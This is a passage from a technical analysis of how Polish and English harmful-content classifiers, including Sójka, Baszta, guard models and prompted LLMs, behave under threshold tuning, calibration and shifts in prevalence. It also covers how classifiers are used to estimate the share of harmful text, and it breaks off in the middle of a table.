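Sójka, the classifier described in *Bielik Guard*, shows how one recipe can appear to flag text readily on one test and sparingly on another. It is a Polish RoBERTa model with 124 million parameters that scores hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm separately. More than 1,500 volunteers rated the 6,885 texts in its dataset. *Bielik Guard* pools the decisions for all five categories in the results below, and the precision on Sójka's own test set is calculated from an F1 of 0.775.

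| | Sójka's own test set | Gadzi Język |
|---|---|---|
| Training texts | 2,295 | 6,285 |
| Test texts | 4,590 | 520 |
| Precision | 0.745 | 0.985 |
| Recall | 0.808 | 0.557 |
| Flags per 100 positives | 108 | 57 |
| False-positive rate | 3.2% | 0.2% |

Sójka flags slightly too many texts on its own test set, which is likely given how the texts are labeled. The model learned to predict the share of volunteers who would choose a category, and it flags a text when the predicted share reaches 50%. But a text counts as positive only if at least 60% of the volunteers who rated it chose the category. Even a model that predicted every share perfectly would therefore raise false alarms on all texts with shares from 50% up to 60%.

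Sójka is very conservative on Gadzi Język. Crime is the right label for 505 of the 520 prompts (97%), so a crime flag is almost never wrong. The two columns come from models trained on different amounts of data, but more training data is unlikely to have lowered recall by 25 points. The prompts are a better explanation, because they are deliberate requests for harmful help, whereas Sójka's dataset mixes ordinary user prompts with social media posts.

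Sójka's results also depend on the version tested. The first release flagged too many texts as crime, and version 1.1 corrected this. On 3,000 real user prompts, flags fell from 110 to 85. The published precision implies that the correction removed 17 false alarms and 8 correct flags. On Gadzi Język, the correction lowered recall from 0.702 to 0.557. Recall on the real user prompts is unknown for both versions, because annotators checked only the prompts that some classifier had flagged.

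The classifier's scores must have changed between the versions, although *Bielik Guard* attributes the difference solely to a corrected threshold. On Gadzi Język, two measures that don't use a threshold got worse: AUROC fell from 0.974 to 0.959, and the root-mean-square error (RMSE), the typical distance between scores and labels, rose from 0.236 to 0.286.

The developers may have lowered all the crime scores instead of raising the threshold for crime. This would have much the same effect on the flags but would also change the RMSE. It would change AUROC too if the calculation pools all five categories, because crime scores would move relative to the others. The ranking within each category would stay the same, which fits the results on Sójka's own test set, where AUROC averaged over the categories is 0.964 for both versions. Retraining the model could also explain the changes, though it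 would probably have altered that average a little.

### Baszta and temperature scaling

Baszta is a competing classifier the same size as Sójka. To build it, Górski and colleagues fine-tuned HerBERT, a Polish relative of BERT, on 26,248 texts with the same five categories. They then tuned it for Gadzi Język, using 172 of that dataset's prompts to calibrate it and the other 348 to test it.

| Classifier | Macro F1 on Gadzi Język |
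|---|---|
| Baszta, threshold 0.5 | 0.493 |
| Baszta, tuned thresholds | 0.603 |
| Baszta, temperature scaling and tuned thresholds | 0.699 |
| Sójka, threshold 0.5 (all 520 prompts) | 0.619 |

Temperature scaling, the correction that Alve and colleagues used to repair calibration, divides z by a constant T:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

A T above 1 moves scores towards 0.5, and a T below 1 moves them towards 0 or 1. A text with z = −2 scores 0.12 at T = 1 and 0.38 at T = 4. Developers normally choose T so that the scores match the observed frequencies on labelled data. Górski and colleagues fitted a separate T for each category.

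There was good reason to suspect the scores, because an earlier version of Baszta scored crime and self-harm texts much lower on Gadzi Język than on validation data. The average score fell from 0.83 to 0.19 for crime and from 0.81 to 0.27 for self-harm. The AUROC for self-harm on Gadzi Język was still 0.94, so the classifier ranked self-harm prompts well but scored most of them below the default threshold.

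It's odd, however, that temperature scaling added almost 10 points after the thresholds had already been tuned. A text gets a flag at threshold t when

z ≥ T × ln(t / (1 − t))

For a single category, a temperature and a threshold together only set a cut-off for z, and the right threshold alone could set the same cut-off.

The threshold search probably didn't go low enough. Flagging all 520 prompts as crime gives an F1 of 0.985 for that category, so the best threshold can't score lower. Yet when Górski and colleagues searched for the best thresholds on all 520 prompts, Baszta scored 0.965 for crime and its first version only 0.675. Temperature scaling moved scores that were crowded near 0 into the range the search covered.

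The same benchmark figures also weaken their claim that adding artificial crime prompts to the training data raised F1 for crime from 0.675 to 0.985. A classifier that flags everything would score 0.985, and an earlier version without those prompts also reached that score.

Górski and colleagues contrast temperature scaling with two other corrections that helped little. Platt scaling replaces the logit z with a × z + b before the sigmoid and fits a and b to labelled data. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases as the original score rises. With either correction, an earlier version of Baszta reached a macro F1 of about 0.22 on Gadzi Język, compared with 0.18 for the raw scores.

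The comparison of methods wasn't fair because Platt scaling and isotonic regression were fitted on ordinary validation data, while the temperatures were fitted on prompts from Gadzi Język itself. Platt scaling includes temperature scaling as a special case, with a = 1/T and b = 0, so it could have produced the same scores if fitted on the same prompts. The difference in results probably came from access to prompts like those in the test.

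### Tuning both classifiers

Comparing a tuned Baszta with an untuned Sójka favours Baszta. Górski and colleagues therefore tuned both on 187 of the 520 prompts and tested them on the remaining 333. The untuned scores below are for all 520.

| Category | Positives among 520 prompts | Sójka at 0.5 | Sójka, tuned | Baszta, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 505 | 0.587 | 0.946 | 0.983 |
| Hate | 43 | 0.045 | 0.478 | 0.490 |
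| Self-harm | 31 | 0.815 | 0.759 | 0.812 |
| Sexual content | 18 | 0.759 | 0.727 | 0.476 |
| Vulgarity | 4 | 0.889 | 1.000 | 0.800 |
| Macro F1 | | 0.619 | 0.782 | 0.712 |

Baszta's 8-point lead over Sójka became a 7-point deficit. Neither is reliable, because the 95% interval for the difference runs from 26 points in Sójka's favour to 5 points in Baszta's. Baszta missed one of the three test prompts used for the vulgarity score, and that miss accounts for 4 of the 7 points.

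Baszta led on micro F1 by 0.929 to 0.903, with a one-sided p-value of 0.011. Górski and colleagues add that they tested five configurations in this way, and correcting for that raises the p-value to about 0.055. They had also chosen their encoder and final model by scores on Gadzi Język, and written artificial training prompts in its style. The tuning was equal, but these earlier choices could already have fitted Baszta to the benchmark.

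The micro F1 scores also mean very little. A program that flags every prompt as crime and never uses the other categories gets 322 of its 333 flags right. The test prompts have 375 positive labels in total, so its micro F1 is

2 × 322 / (333 + 375) = 0.910

This score is higher than the tuned Sójka's and only 2 points below Baszta's. For the crime category, the program scores 0.983, the same as Baszta.

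Górski and colleagues measured a micro F1 of 0.582 for the untuned Sójka on the 520 prompts, while *Bielik Guard* reports 0.712 for what should be the same model and test. Neither paper explains the difference, which is five times as large as Baszta's lead after tuning.

### A threshold that flags every safe text

After tuning, Baszta in effect flagged everything as crime. Its fitted crime threshold was 0.025, with a temperature of 4.3, so by the formula above it flagged any text with z above −15.8, an unscaled score of about one in seven million. It flagged 100% of harmless texts.

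Only about five of the 172 calibration prompts were not about crime, so lowering the threshold could add many correct flags and almost no false alarms. A separate test set from the same benchmark had the same shortage of harmless texts, so testing on it didn't reveal the false-alarm problem.

Górski and colleagues then refitted the temperatures and thresholds on a more balanced collection, in which 1,741 of 4,522 texts were safe. They used half for fitting and half for testing.

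| Baszta's thresholds fitted on | Safe texts flagged | Macro F1, balanced collection | Macro F1, Gadzi Język |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gadzi Język | 100% | 0.742 | 0.700 |
| Balanced collection | 5.5% | 0.952 | 0.496 |

The new thresholds are usable, but on Gadzi Język they do no better than the default threshold originally did. The score of 0.952 probably overestimates performance on new text, since the balanced collection resembles the training data and 4.7% of its distinct texts also appear there. Macro F1 can also hide a failure in one category. The classifier in the first row flagged every safe text as crime but still scored 0.742, because the other four categories made up most of the average.

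### Test texts in the training data

Before testing Baszta on other benchmarks, Górski and colleagues searched its training data for exact copies of the test texts, ignoring capitalization and spacing. They excluded PL-Guard, despite its careful labels and 200 safe texts, because 899 of its 900 texts were in the training set. Baszta's F1 of 0.997 for detecting unsafe texts in PL-Guard therefore measured memorization. They also removed 149 of 1,000 texts from a cyberbullying test and 461 of 24,000 from a collection of social media posts. They found no copies in Gadzi Język.

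An exact search misses paraphrases, lightly edited copies, and subtler adaptation, such as writing training prompts in the style of the test.

Four benchmarks remained. In this table, the tuned scores use thresholds from the balanced collection.

| Benchmark | Baszta, tuned F1 | Sójka F1 at 0.5 | Sójka, tuned F1 | False-positive rate, tuned (Baszta / Sójka) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KLEJ CBD (cyberbullying) | 0.671 | 0.088 | 0.438 | 10% / 9% |
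| PolyGuard-PL (harmful prompts) | 0.562 | 0.290 | 0.475 | 36% / 20% |
| HateCheck-PL (hate test cases) | 0.644 | 0.527 | 0.767 | 33% / 66% |
| BAN-PL (posts removed by moderators) | 0.667 | 0.694 | 0.754 | 86% / 23% |

Baszta would have won three of the four comparisons against an untuned Sójka, but with both tuned, each won two. Sójka won on HateCheck-PL but flagged two thirds of the harmless cases. Most cases there are hateful, as in the English version, so flagging everything would give an F1 of roughly 0.82 and beat both classifiers. Sójka's win on BAN-PL is more convincing because it had a higher F1 and far fewer false alarms. If half of the BAN-PL posts are harmful, flagging every post would score 0.667, the same as Baszta.

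### What a fair report must state

A reader can judge a tuned result only if the paper gives the following information:

- Which texts the developers used for each choice, how many positives those texts contained, and how many runs and settings they tried. *sigmoidF1* suggests setting aside separate data just for thresholds.
- The rule for setting the threshold, and the test scores both at that threshold and at 0.5. The difference is the gain from tuning on texts that the search hadn't seen.
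- How much tuning each rival received. Bethard recommends comparing the best version of each model on resampled test texts if the question is which model is best. If the question is which kind of model is better in general, he recommends varying all the hyperparameters.
- The result of the search for test texts in the training data, and whether it could find near-copies.
- The score of a trivial or very simple classifier on the same test. A linear classifier that used only short sequences of words and letters had a macro F1 of 0.462 on Gadzi Język, just 3 points below Baszta with its usable thresholds.
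- The confusion matrix for each label. From it, anyone can calculate the score for flagging everything and see when a result depends on three prompts.

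## What happens on new text, and how to set the threshold for a use

A precision score from a benchmark applies only to collections with a similar share of harmful text. Most benchmarks contain far more harmful text than ordinary traffic, so a classifier that looks conservative in a test can flag too much in use. The right threshold depends on how common harmful text is where the classifier will run and how serious each kind of error would be.

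### Precision when harmful text is rare

Suppose a classifier has a recall of 0.80 and a false-positive rate of 0.05, and that both stay the same wherever it runs. Its precision is the share of all texts that it flags correctly, divided by the share that it flags at all:

precision = recall × prevalence / (recall × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

The table shows what happens to 10,000 texts at four levels of prevalence.

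| Prevalence | Positives | Correct flags | False alarms | Misses | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 4,000 | 250 | 1,000 | 0.94 |
| 20% | 2,000 | 1,600 | 400 | 400 | 0.80 |
| 7.6% | 760 | 608 | 462 | 152 | 0.57 |
| 1% | 100 | 80 | 495 | 20 | 0.14 |

On a balanced benchmark, this classifier is conservative, with four misses for every false alarm. At 1% prevalence, it has about 25 false alarms for every miss. With a false-alarm rate of 0.05 and a miss rate of 0.20, the two errors are equally common at 20% prevalence (0.05 / (0.05 + 0.20)).

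Written as odds, the formula is simpler:

odds that a flag is right = odds that any text is a positive × recall / false-positive rate

Here the ratio of recall to false-positive rate is 0.80/0.05, or 16. At 1% prevalence the odds start at 1 to 99, so even after a 16-fold increase, a flag is much more likely to be wrong than right. Raising recall to 0.90 would lift precision only from 0.14 to 0.15. To reach a precision of 0.80 with recall still at 0.80, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.2%.

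### Tests on ordinary traffic

*HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested hate speech classifiers on a random sample of the tweets posted on September 21, 2022. The sample had 20,000 tweets for each of eight languages and four English-speaking countries, and three annotators labelled each tweet. On average, 0.7% of the tweets were hateful.

Average precision, the area under the precision-recall curve, had a mean of 87.2% on HateCheck's written test cases, 40% on academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets. These figures exaggerate the decline in the classifiers' ability to rank texts, because a random ranking would score about 69% on the English HateCheck and 0.7% on the tweets. But they do show the performance a moderator would get. In each of the 12 samples, even the best classifier had no threshold at which precision and recall were both above 50%.

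The samples contained few hateful tweets, from 31 for Kenya to 430 for India, so the results for individual countries are uncertain. Classifiers did better where the targets of hate in academic datasets more closely matched those in the samples (a correlation of 0.76). One mismatch was political hate, which was much more common in most of the samples than in the datasets.

In their larger study of 540,000 tweets from the same day, Tonneau and colleagues put the share of hateful tweets at 0.29%. Different definitions may explain part of the gap from *HateDay*'s figure, since *HateDay* counts attacks on political groups and the later study follows Twitter's policy. About half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores, so a threshold at that point would miss the other half while flagging 11 times as many tweets as there are hateful ones. GPT-5.1 also reached high recall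 only with very low precision.

*A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026) reports that ToxiShield, a BERT-based detector made for software developers' conversations, tended to flag too much in a sample of 5,000, often because of an isolated expression of frustration.

But rare positives don't always lead to too many flags, because the false-positive rate can also be much lower on ordinary text than on a benchmark. Yue ran seven encoder classifiers on news comments, 7.6% of which crowd workers labeled toxic. The table gives the results at each classifier's usual threshold, with precision calculated from the published error rates.

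| Classifier | Comments flagged | False-positive rate | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | 3.8% | 1.2% | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| DistilBERT toxicity (martin-ha) | 5.2% | 1.5% | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Dynabench hate | 6.6% | 5.8% | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Detoxify-unbiased | 7.0% | 1.8% | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| RoBERTa toxicity (s-nlp) | 8.3% | 2.7% | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| CardiffNLP offensive | 15.5% | 10.4% | 0.38 | 0.77 |
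| IMSYPP | 37.3% | 33.1% | 0.18 | 0.88 |

Four of the seven classifiers are conservative. Two of them, DistilBERT and Detoxify-unbiased, were trained partly on labels from this same collection, an advantage that a newly deployed classifier would lack. Detoxify's false-positive rate is far lower here than on OLID or HateXplain, partly because Yue used a higher threshold, 0.6.

A classifier can also flag few posts, be wrong about most of those, and still miss most of the toxic ones. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* tested OpenAI's moderation service on Reddit posts about romance games, about 4% of which were toxic. Only 17% of the posts it flagged were toxic (precision 0.17), and it caught 6% of the toxic posts (recall 0.06).

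### A threshold for 95% precision that gave 56%

Other things change besides prevalence. *DACTYL* (Thorat and Caines, 2025) trained encoders to recognise AI-written text and then simulated their use on student essays. It set each threshold on one collection of essays and applied it to another, which included essays by English learners in South Korea and AI-written essays that had been paraphrased or otherwise disguised.

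| | ModernBERT, first essays | ModernBERT, new essays | DeBERTaV3-large, first essays | DeBERTaV3-large, new essays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 95.0% | 56.0% | 95.0% | 94.7% |
| Recall | 97.9% | 91.7% | 97.4% | 91.7% |
| False-positive rate | 1.9% | 93.4% | 1.9% | 6.6% |

ModernBERT's flags don't help identify which of the new essays AI wrote. AI wrote 56.4% of that collection, so flagging essays at random would give the same precision. The very low threshold of 0.0026 wasn't the cause, because ModernBERT still flagged 91% of the human-written essays at the default of 0.5.

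DeBERTa's false-positive rate more than tripled on the new collection. Its precision seems almost unchanged because 56% of the new essays are AI-written, compared with 27% in the original collection. With the original share, the new error rates would give a precision of 84%. In a class where 10% of essays are AI-written, precision would be 61%.

The two models were also trained with different losses. ModernBERT used ordinary cross-entropy, while DeBERTa used a loss that rewards ranking AI-written texts above human ones and gives most weight to the pairs that are hardest to separate. Both the choice of model and the loss seem to matter. On a ranking measure restricted to thresholds with a recall of at least 40% and a false-positive rate of at most 30%, ModernBERT scored 27 out of 100 on the new essays with cross-entropy and 50 with the ranking loss. DeBERTa scored 60 with cross-entropy and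 89 with the ranking loss. Each score comes from a single training run, so the results are weak evidence that the same loss would help a hate or bias classifier.

### Choosing a threshold by what errors cost

If a text has a probability p of being harmful, flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm. Leaving it alone has an expected cost of p times the cost of a miss. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

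p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a wrongful flag and a miss are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. The earlier example had 1,000 texts with calibrated scores, of which 50 scored 0.9, 50 scored 0.6, 100 scored 0.4 and 800 scored 0.02. If a forum automatically deletes every flagged post, and its owners consider a wrongful deletion four times as bad as a miss, their threshold should be 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8.

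| Threshold | Posts deleted | Wrongful deletions | Misses | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 50 | 5 | 86 | 106 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 25 | 56 | 156 |
| 0.35 | 200 | 85 | 16 | 356 |
| Delete nothing | 0 | 0 | 131 | 131 |

The default threshold costs this forum more than having no classifier. The threshold with the highest F1, 0.35, costs more than twice as much as the default.

Automatic deletion and accusations of cheating usually call for high thresholds. Thorat and Caines estimate the effect of a poor threshold at Vanderbilt University, which submitted over 75,000 essays to a plagiarism checker in 2022. A DeBERTa threshold set for a 5% false-positive rate produced a 15.6% rate on the new essays. If students had written all 75,000 essays themselves, the model would wrongly flag about 11,700 of them. At the threshold set for 99% precision, the false-positive rate was 0.66%, or about 500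 essays, and the model still caught 84% of the AI-written essays.

**Human review.** Every flag takes time to read, including the correct ones, so the rule changes to

p > cost of reading one text / cost of a miss

If missing a harmful post is 20 times as bad as having to read a post, the threshold is 0.05. The forum's moderators would then read 200 posts and, if they judged them all correctly, find 115 of the 131 harmful posts. Often the number of moderators is fixed, and the threshold is the score they have reached when they run out of time. In that case, the classifier needs to rank texts well, but its scores don't need to be calibrated.

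In *HateDay*, people would have to read at least 10% of all tweets, or 5.1 million a day in English, to find over 80% of the hateful ones. At the average prevalence of hate, they would read about 18 tweets for each hateful one they found. Reading 1% of tweets would find 20% to 40% of the hateful ones in most samples.

A miss also does more harm when many people see the text. In the larger study, Tonneau and colleagues simulated moderators who started with the tweets that ranked highest on hate score and early engagement combined. With the staff numbers Twitter's owner had reported, this prevented 24.5% of the engagement with hateful tweets. Preventing 80% in English would cost about 1.3% of the company's yearly revenue (95% interval 0.3% to 1.7%) at an assumed wage of $20 an hour, well below the maximum fine of 10% under the UK's Online Safety Act.

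When a classifier filters training data, a false alarm removes one harmless text, and developers often have plenty. Thorat and Caines removed every tweet that Detoxify scored above 0.1 for toxicity, which left about 71,000 of 86,000 to use as examples for LLMs. If the scores were calibrated, that threshold would make sense when leaving in a toxic tweet is nine times as bad as losing a harmless one. But a filter that wrongly flags African American English or neutral mentions of gay people will remove a larger share of those texts than of other texts.

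All these rules assume that the scores are accurate probabilities on the text in question. Scores calibrated at one prevalence are wrong at another, but if nothing else has changed, a developer can correct them:

new odds = old odds × (new prevalence odds / old prevalence odds)

A score of 0.9 on balanced data means odds of 9 to 1. If only 1% of texts are positives, the odds become 9 to 99, a probability of 8%. To delete only posts with a probability above 0.8, the forum would need an original score above 0.997. This correction doesn't help when the model misclassifies a new kind of text, as ModernBERT did. It also doesn't replace a check on harmless text, which Baszta's developers lacked when they fitted thresholds that flagged every safe text as crime.

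### Counting harmful text

Researchers and platforms also use classifiers to estimate how common harmful text is. The share of texts flagged is

measured rate = recall × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

which is the same as the true rate times recall / precision. The classifier with a recall of 0.80 and a false-positive rate of 0.05 gives a measured rate of 42.5% when the truth is 50%, and 5.75% when the truth is 1%. It also hides changes. If harmful text doubled from 1% to 2%, the measured rate would rise only from 5.75% to 6.5%.

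When harmful text is very rare, even a tiny false-positive rate can make a large share of flags wrong. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe how Pinterest estimates the share of views of content that breaks its rules. They calculate that when the true rate of violations is 0.1%, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the measured violations false. Their labels come from an LLM, but the same arithmetic applies to an encoder.

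Solving the equation for the true rate gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator, named after a 1978 paper:

true rate = (measured rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

For a measured rate of 5.75%, this gives (0.0575 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.01, which is correct. But a small error in the false-positive rate changes the result a lot. If a validation study puts that rate at 4% instead of 5%, the corrected rate is 2.3%. If the study puts it at 6%, the corrected rate is below zero.

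Measuring the false-positive rate precisely enough to correct a classifier's count can take more labelling than estimating the rate of harmful text by hand. If 1% of texts are truly harmful and the false-positive rate is measured on 1,000 labelled harmless texts, the uncertainty in that measurement alone moves the corrected rate of harmful text by about 1.8 percentage points either way. Reducing that to 0.2 points takes about 80,000 labelled harmless texts. Labelling 9,500 random texts without using the classifier would give the same margin.

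*Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which searches police crash reports for mentions of pregnancy, avoids this problem by applying the correction only to reports that a first stage had picked out, 78% of which were real cases. The researchers write that if only about one report in a thousand were a real case, the corrected count would be meaningless unless the false-positive rate were almost zero.

The correction also becomes unreliable when recall is close to the false-positive rate, because it divides by the difference between them. The intervals can widen sharply in this case (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026). For ModernBERT on the new essays, the difference is −0.016, so a one-point rise in the measured rate would lower the estimate by about 60 points. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives an interval that accounts for the uncertainty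 in both error rates.

An interval doesn't help if the error rates come from a different kind of text. Dobi and colleagues therefore estimate those rates on samples from the same traffic, and apply the correction when the false-positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate. Without such a sample, a low measured rate is not reassuring. *Catching One in Five* (2026) points out that an automatic check on AI agents that flags nothing may have low recall, and that only human labels can rule this out.

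Human reviewers find more violations with the same number of labels if the sample favours suspicious texts. Pinterest's system is more likely to draw items with many views and high risk scores, then weights each item by one divided by its chance of being drawn. An item that was ten times as likely to be drawn counts a tenth as much, so the estimate isn't biased towards risky items.

### One research question, seven classifiers

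Yue's study shows how these errors can change a research finding. One of its questions is whether larger comment sections are more toxic. According to the crowd's labels, the toxic share rises by 0.32 percentage points each time the number of comments under an article doubles. The table gives the change calculated from each classifier's labels, first at its usual threshold and then with the threshold set so that it flags 7.6% of comments, the same share as the crowd flagged.

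| Classifier | Trend at usual threshold | Trend when flagging 7.6% |
|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | +0.15 | +0.32 |
| Dynabench hate | +0.16 | +0.22 |
| DistilBERT toxicity | +0.25 | +0.36 |
| Detoxify-unbiased | +0.25 | +0.29 |
| RoBERTa toxicity | +0.33 | +0.31 |
| CardiffNLP offensive | +0.56 | +0.30 |
| IMSYPP | +1.58 | +0.34 |

An earlier study of online toxicity used two classifiers, Detoxify and IMSYPP, to check results from Perspective. At their usual thresholds, the two disagree by a factor of ten. They nearly agree when their thresholds are set so that both flag the same share of text, so most of the disagreement came from the thresholds.

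If a classifier made errors at the same rates in small and large comment sections, its trend would be the true trend multiplied by (recall − false-positive rate). For IMSYPP that would be +0.18, far below the measured +1.58, so its extra flags must be more common in large sections. Some of them may reflect real but milder rudeness. When Yue counted the 22% of comments that the crowd most often voted toxic, instead of the top 7.6%, the crowd's trend rose to +0.93. A lower threshold can therefore change what a study measures as well as its accuracy.

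Matching the flag rate doesn't always bring a classifier's results close to those from human labels. In the crowd's labels, toxicity falls by 0.12 points with each level of replies. In IMSYPP's labels, it falls by 0.81 points at the usual threshold and still by 0.50 points when the threshold is set to flag 7.6% of texts.

Correcting a trend for average error rates can make it less accurate. The usual correction divides the trend by (recall − false-positive rate), which undoes the shrinking but also enlarges any part of the trend that uneven errors created. It would turn IMSYPP's +1.58 into about +2.9. The LLM Claude Haiku wrongly shows toxicity rising by 0.93 points per reply level, mainly because it treats the word "you", which is more common in deeper replies, as a sign of toxicity. The correction raises this false trend to +2.02.

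Yue simulated the correction with 2,000 human labels for 471 combinations of model, collection and trend. In 89% of these combinations, the corrected 95% intervals contained the true value less than 90% of the time. Yue also estimated the trend directly from human labels, using the model's scores only to guide which comments people labelled and to fill in the rest. With this method, about 1,000 human labels were enough to rule out Haiku's rising trend.

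## Fine-tuned encoders compared with large language models

On text like its training data, a fine-tuned encoder usually beats a prompted LLM with hundreds of times as many parameters, and it costs far less to run. On unfamiliar text, its advantage shrinks or disappears. The best guard models are more accurate than fine-tuned encoders on chatbot answers and in languages other than English, and prompted LLMs are easier to adapt to a new policy.

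A service that fine-tunes an encoder has to supply labelled texts, from which the encoder learns the policy. With a prompted LLM, the service writes the policy as instructions, sometimes adding a few labelled examples, and the model's parameters don't change. Most guard models are LLMs that their developers have already fine-tuned on a safety policy, so a service can run one without labels of its own.

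### Prompted models on the demographic benchmark

Majumdar and colleagues also tested prompted LLMs on their 12 English datasets about bias against demographic groups. The prompt contained a policy defining the nine kinds of target. In some runs it also contained the five or ten labelled training texts most similar to the text being classified.

| Model | Method | Binary F1 | Miss rate | False-positive rate | Time per text |
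|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | fine-tuned, ordinary loss | 0.908 | 8% | 30% | 13 ms |
| Llama 3.1 70B | policy only | 0.834 | 15% | 53% | 545 ms |
| Llama 3.1 70B | policy and ten examples | 0.888 | 5% | 56% | 591 ms |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | policy and ten examples | 0.874 | 8% | 55% | 630 ms |
| Llama 3.1 8B | policy and ten examples | 0.875 | 2% | 75% | 378 ms |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | policy and ten examples | 0.752 | 36% | 19% | 371 ms |

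RoBERTa-base, the smallest encoder in the study, beats every prompted model and is about 40 times as fast as the 70B ones. When prompted with only the policy, all four general-purpose LLMs score between 0.82 and 0.84, below the 0.85 that flagging every text would score.

The general-purpose LLMs flag too many texts as biased. About 74% of the test texts are biased, but Llama 3.1 70B, when given ten examples, flags about 85%. Llama Guard 3 flags too few, about 52%. It does about as well as the best encoder on hateful posts (an F1 of 0.90 on HateXplain), but it flags almost none of the sentences that tie an occupation to a gender, a kind of bias its safety training probably didn't cover.

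This comparison favours the encoders, because they were trained on the same 12 datasets that the test texts came from. But the large language models prompted with examples also used that training data, so they needed labelled text too.

The LLMs did have an advantage on texts that target two groups at once. RoBERTa-large's miss rate on texts about both gender and sexual orientation differed by up to 44 percentage points from its rate on texts about only one of them. For Llama 3.1 70B with ten examples, the difference was 16 points.

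### Stigmatizing language in patient notes

Landi and colleagues compared the same approaches on passages from delivery notes, each centred on a keyword such as "compliant" or "difficult". They fine-tuned BERT-large and GatorTron, an encoder of similar size whose pretraining text included clinical notes. They also fine-tuned a small Llama model and prompted two 70B models, one of them the medical model Med42. They used a program to search for the best combination of instructions and examples for the 70B models' prompts. The table gives macro F1 over the three classes when every model's input included the keyword.

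| Model | Parameters | Method | Delivery notes | Notes from another hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GatorTron | 345M | fine-tuned | 0.957 | 0.660 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1B | fine-tuned | 0.953 | 0.557 |
| BERT-large | 340M | fine-tuned | 0.946 | 0.593 |
| Med42 | 70B | optimised prompt | 0.870 | 0.618 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70B | optimised prompt | 0.835 | 0.592 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70B | simple prompt | 0.778 | 0.599 |

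On the delivery notes, GatorTron leads the best prompted model by 9 points, and their 95% intervals don't overlap. On notes from the other hospital's emergency and inpatient departments, where the same words have other uses, its lead shrinks to 4 points and the intervals overlap widely, while BERT falls behind Med42. For example, "difficult" was neutral in the delivery notes when it described an extraction, but stigmatizing in the other notes when a patient was called "a difficult historian".

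Familiar text also mattered in the reverse test. Trained on the other hospital's 275 passages, the best encoder scored 0.71 on the delivery notes. The two 70B models scored 0.72 and 0.78 on those notes with a simple prompt and no training examples. For a hospital with no labelled notes of its own, prompting an LLM would therefore have worked at least as well as using an encoder trained on another hospital's text.

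The prompted models depended heavily on the information in the prompt. Llama 3.3 scored only 0.34 when the prompt left out the keyword. The annotators saw the keyword highlighted and judged how the note used it, so they had information that the model lacked.

The fine-tuned Llama does almost as well as GatorTron on the delivery notes, which suggests that fine-tuning matters more there than the encoder design. *Scaling behavior of large language models in emotional safety classification* (Pinzuti, Tüscher and Ferreira Castro, 2025) reports a similar result for Llama models on mental-health texts. On the three kinds of harm with the most data, a fine-tuned 1B model sorted 86% of unsafe texts into the right category, compared with 84% for a 70B model with a few examples in its prompt. But GPT-3.5 wrote both the training and test texts, so the fine-tuned model may have learned GPT-3.5's way of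 writing each category.

### Two Ettin encoders and the judges that taught them

Jeon and colleagues tested all three options on harmful chatbot answers. Their training data was 563,216 answers from 16 chatbots, which seven automatic judges labeled by majority vote. The judges were Llama Guard 3, Llama Guard 4 and five LLMs prompted with different instructions. The judges agreed poorly, scoring 0.23 on a measure where 1 means perfect agreement.

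The researchers fine-tuned two Ettin encoders on these labels and used validation data to choose the thresholds. They then tested the encoders and the judges on 42,899 answers to requests from two other benchmarks, JailbreakBench and AILuminate.

| Classifier | Precision | Recall | F1 | Flags per 100 positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate judge (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 0.743 | 0.792 | 0.767 | 107 |
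| SorryBench judge (GPT-4o mini) | 0.585 | 0.888 | 0.706 | 152 |
| JailbreakBench judge (Llama 3.3 70B) | 0.781 | 0.507 | 0.615 | 65 |
| Ettin 150M | 0.519 | 0.578 | 0.547 | 111 |
| Ettin 400M | 0.304 | 0.854 | 0.449 | 281 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.440 | 0.342 | 0.385 | 78 |
| Claude judge (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 0.190 | 0.994 | 0.319 | 523 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.236 | 0.447 | 0.309 | 189 |
| StrongReject judge (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 0.172 | 0.900 | 0.289 | 523 |

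Both encoders have a higher F1 than four of the seven judges whose votes trained them. The three better judges are all prompted LLMs, and two of them follow the scoring rules of the benchmarks that supplied the test requests, which may have helped them. Only Llama Guard 4 and the JailbreakBench judge are conservative. The prompted LLMs raise between 65 and 523 flags per 100 positives, so prompting alone doesn't determine whether a model flags too much or too little.

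It's unclear what the reference labels measure. According to the paper, they describe the request, not the chatbot's answer. But the 400M encoder flagged 13.4% of the answers, and its precision and recall imply that only 4.8% were labelled positive. The same calculation gives 4.3% for the 150M encoder. If the labels described the requests, far more than 5% would be positive, because both benchmarks contain many harmful requests. The labels must therefore describe the answers in some way, but the paper doesn't explain who or what produced them. If automatic judges did, the test would favour similar judges.

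The encoders also read only the final question and answer, so they can miss harm that is spread over several turns of a conversation.

### Answers on which the judges agree

Jeon and colleagues repeated the test on a subset of answers on which the judges strongly agreed. They also trained a second version of each encoder on the 307,000 training answers that either none or at least five of the seven judges had labeled harmful.

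| Encoder | Training labels | Precision | Recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ettin 150M | all | 0.956 | 0.688 | 0.988 |
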